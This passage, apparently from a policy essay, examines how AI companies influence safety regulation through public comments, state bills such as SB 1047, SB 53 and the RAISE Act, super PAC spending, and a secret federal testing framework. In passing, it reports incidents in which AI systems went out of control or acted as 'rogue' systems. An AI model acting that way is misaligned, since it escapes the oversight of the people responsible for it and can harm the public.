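Tran and colleagues found no reliable difference between groups in how often they cited their own work, although they had also expected businesses to do so most often, as food companies had done in consultations on public health. About half of business comments cite the company's own material. Thirty-eight organisations, 5% of the commenters in this part of the study, made 55% of all self-citations. They were thirteen civil society organisations, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations.

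For research articles alone, universities cited themselves most, in 40% of cases compared with 16% for businesses. The paper's figures contradict its discussion, which states that businesses most often refer to their own research. Businesses do stand out for citing their own preprints, which are papers released before peer review. Preprints made up 64% of businesses' 117 citations to their own research, compared with 39% for universities. This comparison was exploratory and based on small numbers.

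Preprints made up 42% of all research citations and were common in every group. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between organisations and in comment length, no group relied on preprints significantly more than another. AI researchers routinely publish this way, so an official who ignored preprints would miss much of the recent work on testing.

### Information capture in the docket

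The legal scholar Wendy Wagner set out the theory of information capture in 2010. An agency has to consider the comments it receives, but nothing requires commenters to be brief. A company has a reason to send every study and objection it can, because leaving one out might weaken a later court case. Officials spend their time working through the material, while groups with fewer staff can't keep up and may drop out. This can give the company control of the decision even if everything it sends is accurate.

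Tran and colleagues found few technical sources in AI companies' comments, though many would be expected if the companies were using comments to flood officials with material. They concluded that comments alone offer little support for the theory. Their result is consistent with the 2024 interviews by Wei and colleagues, in which flooding officials with material hardly came up. The companies also called for evidence-based policy, yet they supplied less documented evidence than most of the groups they were arguing against.

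However, the main comparison is a weaker test of Wagner's theory than it appears, because the theory concerns the total volume of information, and a model that holds length constant removes much of the difference in volume. In the raw totals, businesses wrote the most comments but made only 748 citations to research, compared with 1,302 by civil society organisations and 1,146 by universities. Trade associations made another 443, which brings industry to 1,191, less than half of the 2,448 that civil society organisations and universities made together. Industry therefore did not dominate the research cited in these dockets.

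The researchers also excluded supplementary attachments, where a company trying to overwhelm an agency might put its material. Only 165 submissions had several attachments, so this probably doesn't change the overall results. More importantly, a developer's most valuable information may have no citation. If an engineer writes that a proposed test would take three months, officials may have no other source for the figure, but the sentence would not count as evidence in this study.

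Tran and colleagues describe civil society groups as "honest brokers", who broaden officials' options, and businesses as advocates for a particular policy. The citation counts can't really establish this, because a campaign group can cite many sources in support of a single demand, and the researchers did not record which policies a comment favoured or how it used its sources.

Citations don't show influence either. Many of the dockets were requests for information that produced no binding rule, so there was no final text to check for changes. Comments are also only the visible part of lobbying. At the White House office that reviews major rules, 65% of those attending meetings with outsiders represented regulated industries and 12% represented public interest groups, according to the Center for Progressive Reform's *New Research Affirms that Corporate Interest Lobbying at OIRA Holds Sway*.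 Rules discussed at such meetings were 29% more likely to change, though controversial rules probably attract both meetings and changes, so the meetings may not have caused all of that difference. A company that expects to meet officials also has less need to put its best evidence in a public comment.

### The 10,000 comments on the AI Action Plan

In February 2025 the White House asked what should go into a national AI Action Plan, and NITRD, a federal research coordination office, published 10,068 responses. About 93% came from individuals, according to the think tank IFP's *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025). Most of these were very short, and about 95% concerned copyright, often its effect on artists. The individuals were responding to a threat to people's work, not to questions about how to test models.

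IFP also extracted 4,784 recommendations from 721 organisations. Of these recommendations, 605 dealt with evidence of AI's risks, including standard tests and incident reporting. The leading developers tended to avoid that subject and concentrated on infrastructure, deregulation and America's position abroad.

The companies wanted different things. *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) found that the industry was generally silent on safety, with Anthropic a notable exception. Anthropic wanted the government to require tests for national security risks if there was evidence that models posed them. IBM preferred voluntary assessments to compulsory outside audits. The paper's totals are less useful for measuring industry participation, because its "civil society" category includes trade associations and companies outside technology, such as JPMorgan Chase.

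The White House published the plan in July 2025. *AI in every home*, by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, compared the plan with comments from 755 organisations. *Mapping the AI Ecosystem*, a student research paper by Dinesh, matched large companies' requests to particular provisions. The table combines their findings with those of IFP and of Carvão and colleagues.

| Subject | What companies asked for | What others asked for | What the plan contained |
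|---|---|---|---|
| State AI laws | Amazon, Google and OpenAI wanted federal rules to override them | Civil society groups tended to welcome local experiments | Instructions to consider a state's AI rules when awarding some federal money |
| Model testing | Amazon and Anthropic wanted federal support for better tests | Many organisations wanted standard tests or incident reporting | Support for research and guidance, but no general duty to test |
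| High-risk uses | Mostly voluntary, industry-led standards | Many organisations wanted safeguards | No new safeguards |
| Data centres | Faster permits | Many organisations wanted more energy and infrastructure | Faster permits and fewer environmental rules |
| Export controls | Google, Meta and OpenAI wanted looser controls, Anthropic stricter ones | Most recommendations favoured stronger or more effective controls | Stronger enforcement |
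| Copyright | Several developers wanted legal protection for training on copyrighted work | Nearly all individuals feared infringement | No mention |

Engadget's *Everyone's a loser in Trump's AI Action Plan* concluded that the leading companies got nearly everything they had asked for except on copyright. Georgetown Law's *Trump Administration Unveils AI Action Plan* called the plan a mixed bag because parts of it reflected conservative complaints about the technology companies. The second description fits the whole plan better, but on testing and high-risk uses, the two subjects closest to technical AI safety rules, the plan was nearer to what most of the large companies wanted.

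This doesn't establish that their comments changed the plan. President Trump had ordered officials to remove barriers to American leadership in AI before they asked for comments, so they may have intended from the start to avoid new duties. Dinesh argues that the similarities can't be a coincidence because the law requires agencies to consider comments. But that requirement applies to proposed rules, and the plan is only advisory.

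Some individual matches are more convincing than others. Meta asked for a nationwide permit for data centres under the Clean Water Act, and the plan told officials to explore one. This match is specific enough to suggest that the plan drew on Meta's idea, though Meta may also have raised it in private. Dinesh also credits Meta with the plan's support for open models because no other leading developer in his sample discussed them, but IBM, which he did not include, had argued for them at length.

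Export controls show a similar problem. Dinesh treats the stricter enforcement as a defeat for industry, but it was close to what Anthropic had requested. Officials may have had their own national security reasons for stricter enforcement, and they tightened it despite opposition from some companies.

The individual comments on copyright are just as hard to interpret. The plan gave artists no new protection, but it also omitted the legal protection that developers wanted. Thousands of angry comments might have helped keep the developers' protection out, as small investors seem to have helped keep out some SEC provisions. The White House may equally have left copyright to the courts for unrelated reasons.

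### How a study could show influence

*Who Gets Heeded?* (Fan and Yao, 2026) comes closer to a suitable method by following individual obligations, such as a deadline or a reporting threshold. Fan and Yao used a language model to match 70,075 comments on 36 selected EPA rulemakings to the obligations each one discussed, then checked whether the EPA had kept, revised or dropped each obligation in the final rule. Human readers agreed closely with the model's matches.

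Obligations that at least five commenters had addressed changed 69% of the time, compared with 52% for the rest. But among obligations in the same rulemaking, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance. The EPA revised obligations that commenters opposed about as often as those they supported. Most revisions affected obligations that nobody had commented on. A study of only successful requests would miss these revisions and could easily credit commenters with changes the agency was making anyway.

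Fan and Yao conclude that inequality arises mainly before an agency responds, because some groups are better able to find and understand the obligations that affect them. Proposals to pay public-interest participants are meant to address this problem. Fan and Yao's evidence on who benefits is limited, since they had to infer from a comment's title whether it came from an organisation or an individual.

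Researchers could test the quiet politics thesis on AI by choosing a binding safety rule that has a published draft. Before the agency finalized the rule, they would record what each company and campaign group wanted from every obligation. They would also count the news coverage of each obligation and ask legislators' staff which ones they expected voters to notice. Comparing obligations within one rule would hold the agency and the political moment constant. The thesis would gain real support if companies won more of their requests on the obscure obligations than on equally important ones that had attracted attention. Meeting logs, earlier drafts and interviews with officials would help establish whether the companies had caused the changes.

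The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal on reporting large training runs could have been a good case for studying what comments change, but President Trump revoked the executive order it relied on before the department had issued a final rule. The EU's code of practice reached a final version, but a study of its drafts would also need records of the developers' private workshops.

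## AI safety laws fought over in public

If Culpepper is right, AI companies should lose ground when a safety law becomes a public fight. Between 2024 and 2026, the companies that wanted light regulation suffered their clearest defeat over whether Congress should override state AI laws, a question anyone could understand. They did better on technical details. California and New York dropped or softened several of the duties that would have burdened developers most, even in bills that attracted national attention, and the federal government settled, out of public view, the terms of its early access to new models.

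### California's two bills

SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, be able to shut a model down, and take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass deaths. Few state bills on technology have drawn so much attention. Nancy Pelosi opposed it, while more than a hundred Hollywood figures and more than a hundred current and former employees of AI companies urged the governor to sign it. The legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

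Newsom objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost rather than how people used them. He also noted in his veto message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, which suggests that structural power played a part. But some university researchers, open-source developers and Democratic members of Congress had also opposed the bill, so the veto doesn't show that the large companies won by themselves.

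Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53. It began as a bill on whistleblowers and public computing power, and in July he added safety duties based on the expert report that Newsom had commissioned after the veto. Newsom signed it in September. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), a large developer must publish and follow a framework that describes how it tests for dangerous capabilities and what precautions it takes when a model passes a threshold. Legislators debated the duty to have a framework in public, but the law lets each developer define the threshold and decide what the framework says.

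The table compares earlier and later texts of SB 1047, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which the state legislature passed in June 2025.

| Bill | Provision | Earlier text | Last text | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Models covered | More than 10²⁶ operations, or similar performance | More than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs | Softened |
| SB 1047 | Penalties before any harm | For any violation | Only for an imminent threat to public safety | Softened |
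| SB 1047 | New regulator | A division with its own staff | A board within an existing agency | Softened |
| SB 1047 | Yearly outside audits | None | From 2026 | Added, then lost with the veto |
| SB 53 | Yearly outside audits | From 2030 | None | Cut |
| SB 53 | Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 15 days | Kept |
| RAISE Act | Yearly outside audits | Required | None | Cut |
| RAISE Act | Releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Banned | No ban | Cut |
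| RAISE Act | Maximum fines | $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | Softened |
| RAISE Act | Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Kept |

The table doesn't fit well with the prediction that companies do best on the provisions voters are least likely to notice. New York cut the ban on releasing an unreasonably dangerous model, which is the easiest of these provisions to explain to a voter, but kept the obscure 72-hour deadline. The burden on developers seems to explain the changes better. Provisions that could delay a release, bring outsiders into the company or lead to large fines mostly disappeared or shrank, while duties to publish plans and report incidents stayed.

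SB 1047 got more public attention than SB 53 but never took effect. Democrats controlled the legislature and the governorship both times, so a change of party can't explain the different results. Anthropic's position did change, from qualified support for SB 1047 to an endorsement of SB 53. But SB 53 required much less, and a company's endorsement of a weaker bill may be a sign of its influence.

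### How New York rewrote the RAISE Act

The RAISE Act changed most after the public votes. The New York Senate passed it almost unanimously on 12 June 2025, according to Andrews in *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*. Governor Kathy Hochul then had until the end of the year to act on it, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. In December she sent legislators a draft that replaced the bill with text almost identical to SB 53, people who had seen the draft told Axios for *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025).

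City & State (2025) called the draft a complete rewrite and reported that the talks at first seemed to have reached a stalemate. Legislative leaders won back some of the original bill's strength before Hochul signed it on 19 December. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that she signed on condition that legislators adopt amendments. She signed those amendments on 27 March 2026. The amending bill, published by the New York State Senate, repeals and replaces the article that legislators had passed.

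The amendments cut the law's fines sharply. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the new penalties, which apply to large developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. For a company just above that threshold, the highest fine for a repeat violation fell from about 6% of a year's revenue to 0.6%. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum is now 0.03%.

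The bill passed a public vote almost unanimously, and private bargaining then weakened it, which is close to what Culpepper would expect. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry, which conflicted with the sponsors' wish for stronger guardrails. Hochul gave a different reason in her signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026): the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

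Matching California also had advantages that don't depend on lobbying. It gave companies one main set of duties and weakened the argument that conflicting state laws were holding the industry back. That argument was especially pressing in December because President Trump had signed an order against state AI laws a week before Hochul acted (Axios, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*, 2025). The rewrite is therefore only suggestive evidence of industry influence.

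Some of the changes went against the companies. California allows 15 days for most incident reports, five times as long as New York. The bill that New York legislators passed defined critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, according to *As New York legislature adjourns, the RAISE Act awaits Gov. Hochul’s signature*. California's figure is more than 50 people, so adopting its language probably lowered the threshold for a catastrophe. The amended law also gives New York's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, broad power to write further rules. It could use that power to restore some of what the legislature gave up, though few voters are likely to follow its rule-making.

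### Illinois keeps the audit

Illinois enacted the kind of audit requirement that California and New York had dropped. Its SB 315 became law in July 2026, and from 2028 large developers must undergo yearly independent audits covering catastrophic risk, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). California chose a voluntary approach two months later with SB 813, which lets organisations apply for official recognition as independent verifiers of AI systems but doesn't require any developer to use one.

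Illinois's SB 315 is the best example of a state adopting a stricter technical provision than earlier states had, but it's weak evidence that public attention was the cause. The bill appears to have received far less national coverage than SB 1047. Illinois was also the third state to act, so its legislators could copy duties that developers were already meeting in California and focus on one addition. Worry about AI in general had grown by 2026, which may have made the addition easier to pass even if few voters knew about it.

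The audit could also turn out to be less strict than it looks, depending on who counts as a qualified auditor, which records the auditor can see and what happens after a bad result. A developer that expected to choose a sympathetic auditor might have had little reason to fight the audit requirement, so the fact that the requirement survived doesn't prove that the industry lost.

### Attempts to override state laws

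In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Senators tied the moratorium to federal money for broadband, and two Republicans, Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, then negotiated a five-year version with exceptions for subjects such as child safety. Critics said the exceptions would not work, and Blackburn withdrew her support. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

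The vote fits the thesis, because many technology companies had wanted the moratorium and lost once the proposal became well known. But the margin overstates the opposition. Many Republican senators had seemed ready to accept a compromise days earlier, and once that compromise collapsed, they had nothing to gain from voting for a provision that was bound to fail.

Federalism also mattered. Seventeen Republican governors had asked Congress to drop the moratorium, and they might have defended their states' powers even if nobody had been following the issue. The industry was divided too, since Anthropic's chief executive had publicly opposed the ten-year version. Public attention probably helped bring these opponents together, but the vote can't show how much difference attention made by itself. The vote was also about whether states could regulate AI, a much simpler question than how a developer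 should test a model.

Another attempt at an override failed late in 2025, when Republican leaders could not get one into the annual defence bill. On 11 December, Trump signed the executive order that preceded New York's law. It authorised federal lawsuits against states whose AI laws the administration thinks hinder innovation, as Fisher Phillips' *New York governor signs sweeping AI safety law* explains. The order gave opponents of state laws part of what they wanted without a vote in Congress.

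However, an order can't do what the moratorium would have done, because states generally keep their laws unless Congress overrides them. New York and Illinois both went ahead. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that the industry's central demand in the midterms was still a single national framework. Even the draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in 2026 would have overridden some state laws.

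### Super PACs and the Bores race

OpenAI, Anthropic and a few executives and investors gave more than $180 million to industry-linked political groups ahead of the 2026 midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). The groups included super PACs and "dark money" groups, which don't disclose their donors. The total includes donations to rival camps and counts money given, not money spent on campaigns. Anthropic made some of its donations on the condition that the recipient not use them on elections.

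The money supported two main networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found from campaign finance records that the two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million on a single candidate.

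The candidate was Alex Bores, a member of the New York Assembly who co-wrote the RAISE Act and was running for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future told the Associated Press that it supported AI regulation but thought Congress should take the lead (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*). Some of its advertisements attacked Bores's former job at Palantir, a data company that works for the immigration authorities, rather than the RAISE Act. By the end of the race, Leading the Future had spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First had spent about $15 million for him (Sataua, 2026, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*).

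Bores came second to Micah Lasher in the June primary (CBS News, *Assemblyman Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic House primary in NY-12*, 2026). The result is little evidence of what voters thought of AI safety rules, because Lasher had campaigned on AI safety too and later called for "aggressive federal regulation" of the companies. Lasher was also a former aide to the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, and that may have mattered more than either network's advertising. Bores had warned that the spending would deter other legislators from regulating AI, but SB 315 became law in Illinois a month after he lost.

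After the primaries, the networks mostly stayed out of close races. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. The table shows seven competitive races in which at least one network had spent money. Its figures come from Sataua and from White (2026), *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*.

| Race | Leading the Future and linked groups | Public First | Winner |
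|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | – | Annie Andrews (D) |
| Florida, 25th District | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D) | $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz (D) |
| Montana, 1st District | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | – | Sam Forstag (D) |
| North Carolina, 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R), in the primary | – | Don Davis (D) |
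| Colorado, 8th District | – | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Manny Rutinel (D) |
| Alabama, 2nd District | – | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R), in the primary | Shomari Figures (D) |
| Nebraska, Senate | – | $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts (R) |

Leading the Future's side won one of its four races, and Public First's won two of its four. Party explains the results much better than the groups' involvement does. Democrats won all six races in which they had a candidate, and in Nebraska the Republican beat an independent. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats also won control of Congress. In South Carolina, Andrews did attack her opponent over the money, using the nickname "Data Center Darline", but a Democrat might have won that year anyway.

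AI safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on the election by mid-October, according to *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026). Some donors were researchers at OpenAI and other AI organisations. Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million to Leading the Future, partly because of a revolt by OpenAI staff. Employees of a regulated company can therefore limit its influence with little involvement from ordinary voters.

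Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, blame the network's troubles on that revolt, on partisan moves that alienated some of its donors, and above all on its failure to foresee a backlash after AI systems went out of control in several incidents. By October, Leading the Future was even spending $200,000 to support a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act. That month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI money in politics was clearly not working, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

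Altman's remark may be too pessimistic from the industry's point of view. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) says cryptocurrency companies use the same tactic, giving fairly small sums to likely winners to reward loyalty and improve their record. Such money can hardly change who wins, but it may help a company get a meeting later, when a committee is defining an incident, and election results would not reveal that influence.

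### The framework nobody can read

During the campaigns, the federal government was making its own arrangements with developers. The voluntary testing framework comes from an order Trump signed in June 2026, which called for officials to have access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The terms of that access amount to technical AI safety rules. As of early November, the administration was still refusing to release information on those terms, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

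The order states that it creates no licensing requirement, but officials have used other powers to control releases. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, then let them return on 1 July. OpenAI limited the release of another model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

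Despite public attention to AI, nobody outside the negotiations had seen the details, so no candidate could campaign against a particular clause. Federal rules on incident reporting may also stay unpublished. The Super Intelligence Force, a new federal body, met for the first time in October and asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to set up reporting mechanisms. New York's 72-hour deadline is in a published law, so anyone can compare it with California's. If the federal rules are not published, the public will not be able to compare them with either state's.

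Secrecy doesn't show that the companies are getting their way. Anthropic almost certainly didn't want to withdraw its best models, so the executive branch may be gaining more from the arrangement than the developers. Officials also have reasons to keep some details private, since a full account of what they test for could help someone misuse a model. The arrangement also doesn't fully fit Culpepper's idea of quiet politics, because even specialists who want to follow the subject can't.

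The Democrats' victory could change that. Once they take control of Congress in January 2027, their committees can demand the framework and question the officials who negotiated it.

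## Ways to raise public attention, and what they achieve

Scandals make more people aware of obscure subjects than the other measures do, but the attention usually focuses on an industry as a whole and may fade before anyone writes the detailed rules. Published drafts and records reach far fewer people, but those people are more likely to read a particular clause. Scandals and publication have both achieved the most when someone already had a text to propose.

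### Scandals and the people who use them

In *Billionaire Backlash* (2026), Culpepper and Taeku Lee, a political scientist at Harvard, argue that a corporate scandal creates an opportunity for reform, but that a law follows only if a policy entrepreneur is ready to use it. A policy entrepreneur is someone who works on a reform for years and waits for a chance to get it passed.

The two told Grossmann (2026), in *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?*, that many people resent large companies but have no good way to show it at elections, because candidates seldom offer to do anything about the problem. They said a scandal gives everyone the same information at the same time, makes a hard issue look simple, and turns quiet discontent into anger that politicians can see.

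The main American example in Culpepper and Lee's *The Art of the Shitty Deal* is Senator Carl Levin's investigation of the financial crisis. His subcommittee subpoenaed emails from Goldman Sachs, and staff found bankers calling an investment they had sold to clients a "shitty deal". Levin read the phrase out at a hearing in 2010. Republicans had been blocking the Dodd-Frank Act, and they still disliked it, but they gave up within days because they did not want to defend Goldman on television. The paper argues that the hearings gave American media a clear story line, with one bank as the face of the crisis.

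AI companies may face similar hearings. House Democrats have been preparing a select committee on AI with subpoena power, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Such a committee could obtain a developer's internal messages about a test, and one embarrassing message might draw more attention to testing than years of reports. On Culpepper and Lee's account, someone would also need a bill setting out how testing should change.

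Scandals don't always build broad support for regulation, even when the culprit is obvious. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, left-leaning media blamed weak regulation, while right-leaning media blamed the dishonesty of its founder, a large Democratic donor. Americans never agreed on a remedy. Reading that Exxon had known about global warming for decades increased support for climate regulation among Democrats but not among Republicans. An AI scandal could divide people in the same way if they already saw AI as a partisan issue.

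Lee conceded that the average effect might be small if researchers pooled every scandal. The book selects cases where reform was possible, so it can't show how often reform follows a scandal. The claim about policy entrepreneurs is also hard to test, because any law that passes has had someone pushing for it. The most useful evidence would come from scandals where a proposal was ready and still failed.

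### What the bank scandal experiments measured

There is better evidence that news of a scandal changes opinions. Culpepper, Jung and Lee, in *Banklash*, surveyed 27,673 people in Australia, France, Germany, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States in early 2020. In an experiment, about 17,500 of them then read one article each, based on real news coverage. The control group read ordinary business news about a company outside banking. Other groups read one of five versions of an article about a real scandal at a large bank, such as Wells Fargo in the United States.

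Everyone then responded to six statements, including one that bank executives who take excessive risks should face jail. The researchers combined the answers into a scale from 1 to 5, with higher scores showing more support for strict regulation.

| Version of the scandal story | Increase in support for regulation |
|---|---|
| The scandal alone | 0.10 |
| With comments from a left-wing party | 0.10 |
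| With comments from a right-wing party | 0.13 |
| With an account of banks capturing their regulators | 0.12 |
| With the story of one victim | 0.11 |

These effects are 13% to 17% of a standard deviation, a measure of how much people's answers vary. The average would rise by 0.10 if one reader in ten moved up one point and nobody else changed their answer. The differences between the versions could be due to chance. Lee had expected the victim's story to work best, as many campaigners probably would.

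Later that year the researchers repeated the test with different banks, using only the version about capture, and found a smaller effect of 0.06. Results for individual countries were less consistent. Effects were significant in Australia, France, Germany and the United States in the first experiment, and in Australia, France and the United Kingdom in the second. Switzerland showed no significant effect either time, perhaps because the Swiss trust their banks more.

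The experiments did not test whether public attention affects technical rules. The researchers deliberately wrote the six statements in everyday language, and none mentioned a technical detail such as a capital ratio. The statements also measured support for regulation rather than salience. Participants had just read the article, which many voters would have skipped. According to a summary of the project on CORDIS, the EU's research database, anger accounts for the effect. Anger at a company may help a bill pass, but it does not help legislators decide how to define an incident.

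### How Snowden's leaks changed a privacy law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is a well-documented case of a technical law that gained public attention midway through the legislative process. The Commission proposed it in January 2012. Technology companies lobbied hard, and members of the European Parliament pasted some of the companies' positions into amendments, according to Good Authority. Moulonguet counts 3,998 amendments. In late May 2013, Jan Philipp Albrecht, the Green member in charge of the bill, warned that Parliament was only watering down existing law.

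About a week later, newspapers began to publish documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, describing how American and British intelligence agencies collected data from companies such as Google, Facebook and Microsoft. In *How the Snowden Revelations Saved the EU General Data Protection Regulation*, Rossi (2018) tested Culpepper's thesis on what followed and found that coverage of internet privacy tripled in leading newspapers in the five largest EU countries. Albrecht and his allies condemned the influence of foreign companies, and Kalyanpur and Newman, in *The GDPR transforms privacy rights for everyone*, note that European companies were tainted by association. The lead committee approved a strong text in October 2013 with one vote against, and 621 members of the full Parliament voted for it the following March.

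Albrecht had proposed restoring a safeguard against US surveillance requests that the Commission had removed from its own draft under American pressure. According to the digital rights group EFF, the amendment had no realistic chance before June 2013. The deadline for new amendments had passed by the time the leaks appeared, so Parliament could adopt the safeguard only because its supporters had already submitted it.

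The next stage was less favourable to privacy campaigners. The Council, where national governments negotiate, agreed its own version before the two institutions settled the final law in 2016. Jockum Hildén found that the leaks had little effect on the Council's position, which favoured business interests and national exceptions, according to the University of Helsinki's summary of his research, *Doctoral dissertation*. The table compares three provisions at each stage.

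| Provision | Commission, 2012 | Parliament, 2014 | Final law, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest fine | €1 million or 2% of global turnover | €100 million or 5% | €20 million or 4% |
| Consent to the use of personal data | Explicit | Explicit | Unambiguous, and explicit mainly for sensitive data |
| Data requests from foreign authorities | No specific rule | Company needs a regulator's approval | Valid only under an international agreement, with exceptions |

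Parliament's gains shrank but did not disappear. The highest fine, for example, was still twice the percentage that the Commission had first proposed.

Scholars disagree about how much of this was due to public attention. Rossi thinks it reversed the balance of power in Parliament. Moulonguet argues that Albrecht and the lead committee mattered more than most other factors, and Janciute considers institutions decisive, partly because of how they reacted to the Snowden leaks. These explanations are partly compatible, since a skilled legislator can do more with a scandal than a passive one. Rossi's measure counts any article that mentioned privacy and the internet, so it would include spying stories that never referred to the regulation. It shows that internet privacy became salient, but not that readers knew about the rules on consent.

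Culpepper compares this with the United States, where the Obama administration had no privacy bill ready when the leaks appeared. It later produced one after close consultation with technology companies, but the draft satisfied neither the companies nor privacy campaigners, and it failed. The comparison supports his argument about timing, although the scandal also involved Obama's own intelligence agencies, which made it harder for his administration to exploit.

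### A leaked bill and a promised rewrite

A leak can also draw attention to the wording of a rule. On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) described the company as on the defensive.

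Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, replied within days, and *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his reply at length. The table's entries on the draft and the criticism draw on *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) and *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026).

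| Draft provision | Criticism | Cimino's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Federal law overrides some state AI laws | States could no longer suspend a model over catastrophic risk | Anthropic would rewrite the wording and leave states a larger role |
| Officials must persuade a court before they can block a model | The court must weigh harm to the developer, but need not weigh the harm of leaving the model available | A meaningful legal standard was right, but Anthropic would discuss it |
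| Blocking requires an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | The threshold is too high | It was probably time to re-evaluate the threshold |
| Outside evaluators need no licence | They would compete to offer the easiest audit | States should have a role in setting standards for evaluators |

The firmest promise was about state laws, the most widely contested of the four subjects. On the legal test for blocking a model, Anthropic offered only further discussion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* reports that in December Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he had not read the text and that its wording on state laws was too broad, but that the company's position on regulation had not changed.

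The promise came soon after the criticism and addressed it directly, which is fairly good evidence that disclosure changed what a company was asking for. It does not show that disclosure changed the law. Congressional staff might have rejected the same clauses in private, and Anthropic said it had always meant the draft as a basis for discussion.

Ordinary voters played little visible part. The influential critics were lawyers, campaigners and specialist writers who could compare the draft with existing law, but growing public worry about AI strengthened their position. Hashim points out that Obernolte and Trahan had written their bill before a summer of incidents with rogue AI systems, when AI safety was much less salient. Public concern probably made looking weak on safety more damaging for Anthropic, and the leak gave the critics specific clauses to attack.

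Legislators can also invite this kind of scrutiny by publishing drafts themselves. Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft in June 2026, and a safety group immediately objected that it did too little, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Publishing the draft let critics respond before the bill's formal introduction in July, though it probably attracted less interest than a leaked draft would have.

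### Incident reports, whistleblowers and lobbying records

Companies' incident reports could be a steady source of news, but only if the public can read them. California, for instance, keeps individual reports confidential and will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027. From these summaries, a newspaper could report that the number of incidents had doubled, but not which company was responsible or which safeguard had failed.

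Environmental law shows that fuller disclosure can change companies' behaviour. After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, Congress required American factories to publish their releases of toxic chemicals every year. James Hamilton found that companies' share prices fell when the first figures came out in 1989. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen later found that the companies with the largest falls then cut their reported emissions more than others in their industries. The disclosures had this effect even though the companies calculated the figures themselves.

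AI incidents are harder to compare than tonnes of a chemical, because the number a developer finds depends on how it looks for them. A simple ranking could make the most careful company look worst, so reports would need to describe how each developer tested. That would also draw journalists' attention to test methods, which almost nobody follows otherwise.

Whistleblower protection is meant to reveal what companies omit from their reports. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities or within the company, but it doesn't specifically protect them if they go to the press. EU law can also protect public disclosure, for example when the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent. California's approach may improve enforcement without raising public attention.

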